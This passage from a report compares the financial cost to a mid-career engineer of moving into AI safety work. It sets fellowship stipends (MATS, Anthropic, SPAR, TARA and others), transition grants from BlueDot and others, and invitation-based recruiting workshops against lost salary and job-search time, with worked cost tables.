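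Stipends affect who competes for jobs even if the number of jobs is fixed, and employers say they want more experienced candidates. The number of jobs can also grow. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, which employ other people. Because supervisors are scarce, one good senior researcher may create several jobs for juniors, and an engineer might become such a researcher within a few years of a fellowship.

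The jobs argument also undercuts the budget argument. If fellows are already waiting for jobs, a programme that gives up 22 places in 100 to pay the remaining fellows properly loses mostly people who would have had to wait too. Each of those places matters only if there is useful work for the person who fills it.

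## Higher stipends, part-time places and transition grants

The engineer in the earlier examples could lose $82,300 by going to MATS: $22,300 during the fellowship and $60,000 in a four-month job search. Higher stipends reduce the loss during the fellowship, but not the loss during the job search. Part-time places let people keep their salaries, and transition grants can pay for months that no fellowship covers. Some organisers would skip the fellowship and recruit experienced people directly.

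### Stipends that approach a salary

In 2024 Anthropic announced a fellowship focused on helping "mid-career technical professionals" move into safety research, though it accepted applicants at any career stage. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months at 40 hours a week. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the stipend at $2,100 a week. At that rate the engineer would have lost $35,400 over the six months, more than they would lose now over 12 weeks at MATS.

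Anthropic has since raised the rate by 83%. For fellows starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus benefits that vary by country. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the same rate for the autumn cohort. The new rate is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, so the engineer would finish the four months about $6,600 better off. Fellows can work remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada, so parents don't have to leave home. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so people without the right to work in one of those countries can't benefit from the higher rate.

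Anthropic said in 2024 that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in safety work but unsure how to move into it. In its 2026 listing, Anthropic gives no reason for the higher stipend. It no longer mentions mid-career professionals and invites "promising technical talent" whatever their experience. It may have raised the stipend more to compete for good engineers than to help them with expenses such as mortgages.

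More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% later joined the company full-time. If the engineer had a 35% chance of going straight into a job there, and otherwise searched for four months, the expected cost of the search would fall from $60,000 to $39,000. But Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by experience, and it may hire recent graduates and 45-year-olds at very different rates.

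Other programmes pay less. MATS kept its weekly stipend about the same from summer to autumn 2026, before raising it for winter 2027. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) paid $25,000 for 12 weeks in San Francisco, plus travel and meals. It was for professors and other scholars in fields such as law and economics, and ran from June to August, when many professors have no teaching and can attend without resigning.

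According to its partner AE Studio, the AI Alignment Foundation offered $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time remote research, with six places open to people at any career stage. OpenAI's fellowship, which runs until February 2027 and allows remote work, pays a monthly stipend, but the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't include the amount.

This is how the engineer would fare on each set of terms, leaving aside whether they would qualify:

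| Programme | Stipend per week | Length | Engineer's pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $1,250 | 12 weeks | $26,500 short |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 | 12 weeks | $22,300 short |
| AI Alignment Foundation, 2026 | $1,500 | 8 weeks | $15,700 short |
| Center for AI Safety, 2026 | $2,080 | 12 weeks | $16,500 short |
| Anthropic, at launch | $2,100 | 26 weeks | $35,400 short |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $3,850 | 17 weeks | $6,600 ahead |

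The eight-week programme costs the engineer less than MATS only because it is shorter. Someone who resigns to do it still has to look for a job afterwards, and has had four fewer weeks to learn skills that would help them find one.

Two organisations offer a salary instead of a stipend. Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, advertised remote fellowships of 6 or 12 months at $80,000 to $140,000 a year, depending on experience and location. According to its *Fellow*, the organisation aimed to hire fellows as full-time employees with benefits. The engineer would still take a large pay cut, but a policy adviser might well earn more.

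In August 2026 MATS announced a 6-to-24-month Residency for experienced researchers. It pays $155,000 to $285,000, with health insurance, a pension plan and paid holiday. MATS will also contribute up to $25,000 towards relocation, including costs for a partner and children. This removes almost every other cost for those who get in, though they will still have to look for a job afterwards.

But MATS will take at most 30 residents a year, and it expects applicants to all three tracks to show research experience or ability. The track for people from neighbouring fields explicitly excludes anyone new to research. The engineer could apply only if their work already amounted to research, and a head of operations with 20 years' experience would have little chance. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

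Neither Anthropic nor MATS appears to have published figures on how experienced their applicants were before and after a rise in pay, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra money attracted more people like the engineer or just went to people who would have come anyway.

### Keeping the job

Participants in a part-time programme can keep their current jobs, so they lose no pay and don't risk having to look for their next job without an income.

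In *SPAR Spring 2026*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) invite professionals as well as students to apply to SPAR. They report that past participants have published at major machine learning conferences and found part-time and full-time jobs in AI safety. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, a count it calls conservative. But the count covers student groups and workshops as well as SPAR, and doesn't show how many people had kept a job while taking part.

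SPAR has also become more competitive. It received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or slightly more than one in 12 applicants.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) trains people who can't leave their jobs or families for months. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports on its first round, held in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. The 21 participants met on 14 Saturdays, from 9.30 to 5, to work through a technical course in pairs and complete a small project. Most weeks they also studied alone for about three and a half hours. The whole course took roughly 140 hours, and 19 people finished. On average, they put their chance of completing the material alone at 42%.

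TARA charged a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and paid back 165 to everyone who finished. The deposit tests commitment at a much lower cost than giving up a salary, and it doesn't favour people with savings. The programme cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, although volunteers did much of the organising.

In 2026 TARA reported that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from the previous year had found a fellowship or job in AI safety within a year. This is encouraging for such a cheap course, but the group included students as well as working engineers. Those who won a full-time fellowship may still have had to decide whether to leave their jobs.

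Part-time work often seems to lead to a full-time fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles and found that 13 people had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, which tied for the most between any two programmes. The true number may be higher, because Clay thinks people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. For these people, part-time work delayed the loss of income but didn't prevent it, though it may have improved their odds once they took the risk.

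Research in the evenings is also hard to sustain. A full-time software engineer who replied to Marais was volunteering for a group that works on AI and animals, and was proud of the work but struggled to contribute much alongside a job. The engineer would happily have taken a large pay cut to do it full-time, but kept losing places on funded programmes to stronger candidates.

The former Russian-language editor similarly complains in *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* that building a record after work leaves less time for rest, health and relationships. The editor thinks people who can spend six months building one without an income rely on savings, family or unusually light obligations.

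The editor proposes paying people for small, clearly defined tasks that they can do alongside a job, such as evaluating a model, translating a text or assisting a researcher. The editor argues that the tasks should be small because funders might object that money is limited and newcomers are unproven. A small task would give the funder work it can check and the newcomer something to show an employer.

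Somebody still has to define each task and review the result, and the field is short of people who can supervise. In *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, Marais suggests making this easier with contract templates, guides to scoping projects and a shared place to post freelance work.

Some funding for small projects already exists. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 Rapid Grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. They pay for projects, events and tests of an idea, and can cover the recipient's time. An average grant would cover 37 hours of the engineer's time at their current pay. It would also cover most of the babysitting for a three-month SPAR project at ten hours a week, assuming a rate of $25 an hour.

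### Paying for the move itself

BlueDot also makes larger grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. By late 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these *Career Transition Grants*, an average of about $63,000. The application takes around 45 minutes, and applicants get a decision in about two weeks. Recipients agree a budget and timetable, send weekly updates, and get advice and introductions.

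For the engineer, $63,000 would replace four months' salary, or pay the household's fixed bills of $7,500 a month for eight months. It can therefore cover time that a stipend doesn't, such as a gap between finishing a project and starting a job. Recipients who find full-time work early return the unspent money, so those who take longer to find it keep more of the grant.

BlueDot does not let grant recipients hold even a part-time job during the grant, so they have to resign or persuade an employer to give them several months' leave. The grant isn't a salary, and recipients have to sort out their own tax.

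BlueDot also looks for recent evidence that applicants are already moving into the field, such as research, writing or technical work. Professional achievements can count, which helps experienced people. Applicants whose record isn't enough must produce the evidence in their spare time, before a grant gives them more time for it. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia.

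Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to applicants from any country and pays for degrees, which BlueDot generally doesn't. Its examples of people it would fund include a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore, a management consultant who wants three, and a professor taking a year's sabbatical. It aims to decide within six weeks. Coefficient Giving looks for applicants who couldn't otherwise find enough money, whereas BlueDot requires only that its grant would improve the applicant's plan.

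Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, including Alexandra Souly and Bryce Cai. Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in London and now tests AI models for the British government's AI Security Institute. Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, used a grant to take an internship that became a full-time job. Cai thinks the move would have taken several months longer without the money.

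The funder chose to publicise these successes, and none of the four profiles describes somebody with ten years in another field. Cai's estimate is useful because it is modest. A grant that brings a good researcher into the field a few months earlier may still be worth making, but it isn't the same as recruiting somebody who would otherwise never have joined.

The Long-Term Future Fund, an older funder, tried to tie grants to what people could earn elsewhere, and in 2023 it commonly offered new grantees about 70% of their likely pay in industry. At that rate, the engineer would get $10,500 a month, compared with $6,400 at MATS. One of the fund's managers saw the discount as a compromise, reasoning that much lower pay would lose talented people to industry, while full pay might attract applicants who wanted easy money with little supervision.

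The fund's published guidance mentioned people with "several years" of experience, and a reader thought this left out very senior applicants. A fund manager replied that the fund was keen to support people with ten years or more. But the fund was short of money at the time and had put on hold about 40% of the grants it thought good enough to make, so a family couldn't plan a resignation around a grant that might arrive months late.

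In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, Linnik and Ismaili's report on 25 interviews, one person who had successfully changed careers called transition grants "opaque and difficult to navigate from the outside". BlueDot's published terms are clear enough about money and deadlines. Outsiders are more likely to struggle to explain in the application how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, since a good answer depends on knowing what the field considers useful.

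### Recruiting by invitation

Grants only help people who have already decided to apply. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* sets out a way to reach people earlier, in three steps:

1. Organisers pick people with outstanding records and invite them to a weekend workshop, after about a week's reading.
2. Those who want to change careers get a transition grant, which also shows them that somebody in the field is willing to back them.
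3. Organisers match them with a co-founder, a team of advisers or an employer.

The model for the workshop is Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers went through a decade of competition results, invited the best debaters directly and gave them two days of talks and discussion. They are now helping interested debaters with applications. The proposal is to do the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals. This may be harder for groups without published rankings, such as hospital managers and heads of operations.

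A workshop takes a weekend of the engineer's time. If an employer meets the engineer there and makes an offer before they resign, the engineer avoids the $60,000 cost of a job search. This is the proposal's main financial advantage, and it depends entirely on the matching step, which is still only an idea.

One reader was "pretty skeptical" that a week's reading and a weekend could give people enough background, except perhaps for operations staff who could learn the rest on the job. The proposal advises organisers to leave out the field's internal disagreements, on the grounds that motivated people will study them later. The reader thought that most people can gain only a shallow understanding of them on their own and need help to see how others view the problem. The reader also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy, but agreed that a short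 event could spark interest.

Kairos considers short residential workshops the best method it knows for getting people to move into full-time work, and plans to run some for mid-career professionals. This supports only part of the proposal, because Kairos is talking about people who already know something about AI safety, while Praxis invited people for their debating. Kairos also gives no figures on how many workshop participants changed jobs.

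### What the engineer would still have to pay

Suppose the engineer has two children, a mortgage and a partner whose income can't cover the bills. The table compares the remedies, assuming training takes 12 weeks unless a programme sets its own length.

| Remedy | What it covers | What the engineer still bears |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | $19,200 of the $41,500 in lost pay | $22,300, plus $60,000 if the search takes four months |
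| Anthropic fellowship | All the lost pay | The job search, unless Anthropic makes an offer |
| MATS Residency | Salary, insurance and relocation for 6 to 24 months | A later job search, and the need for a research record |
| SPAR or a small paid task | Avoids any loss of pay | Evenings, weekends and perhaps childcare |
| Average BlueDot grant | $63,000 of the $101,500 lost in training and a four-month search | $38,500, and the loss of the old job |
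| Workshop and job match | Avoids the search if an offer comes before resignation | A weekend, and the risk that no offer comes |

The BlueDot grant would leave the engineer $43,800 better off than MATS over the same seven months or so. It would cover the household's fixed bills for the whole period, with about $12,000 left for food and tax. But the engineer would not automatically get a mentor or a group of colleagues.

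This family would lose the least money if the engineer started while still earning a salary. A SPAR project or a paid task costs little, shows whether the engineer likes the work and produces the evidence that BlueDot asks for. The engineer could then ask for unpaid leave, and resign only after getting a job offer or a grant. This might take a year of evenings, so it won't work for a parent whose evenings are already full.

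Even this route doesn't protect the engineer from a lasting cut in pay, and no stipend or transition grant makes up for one.
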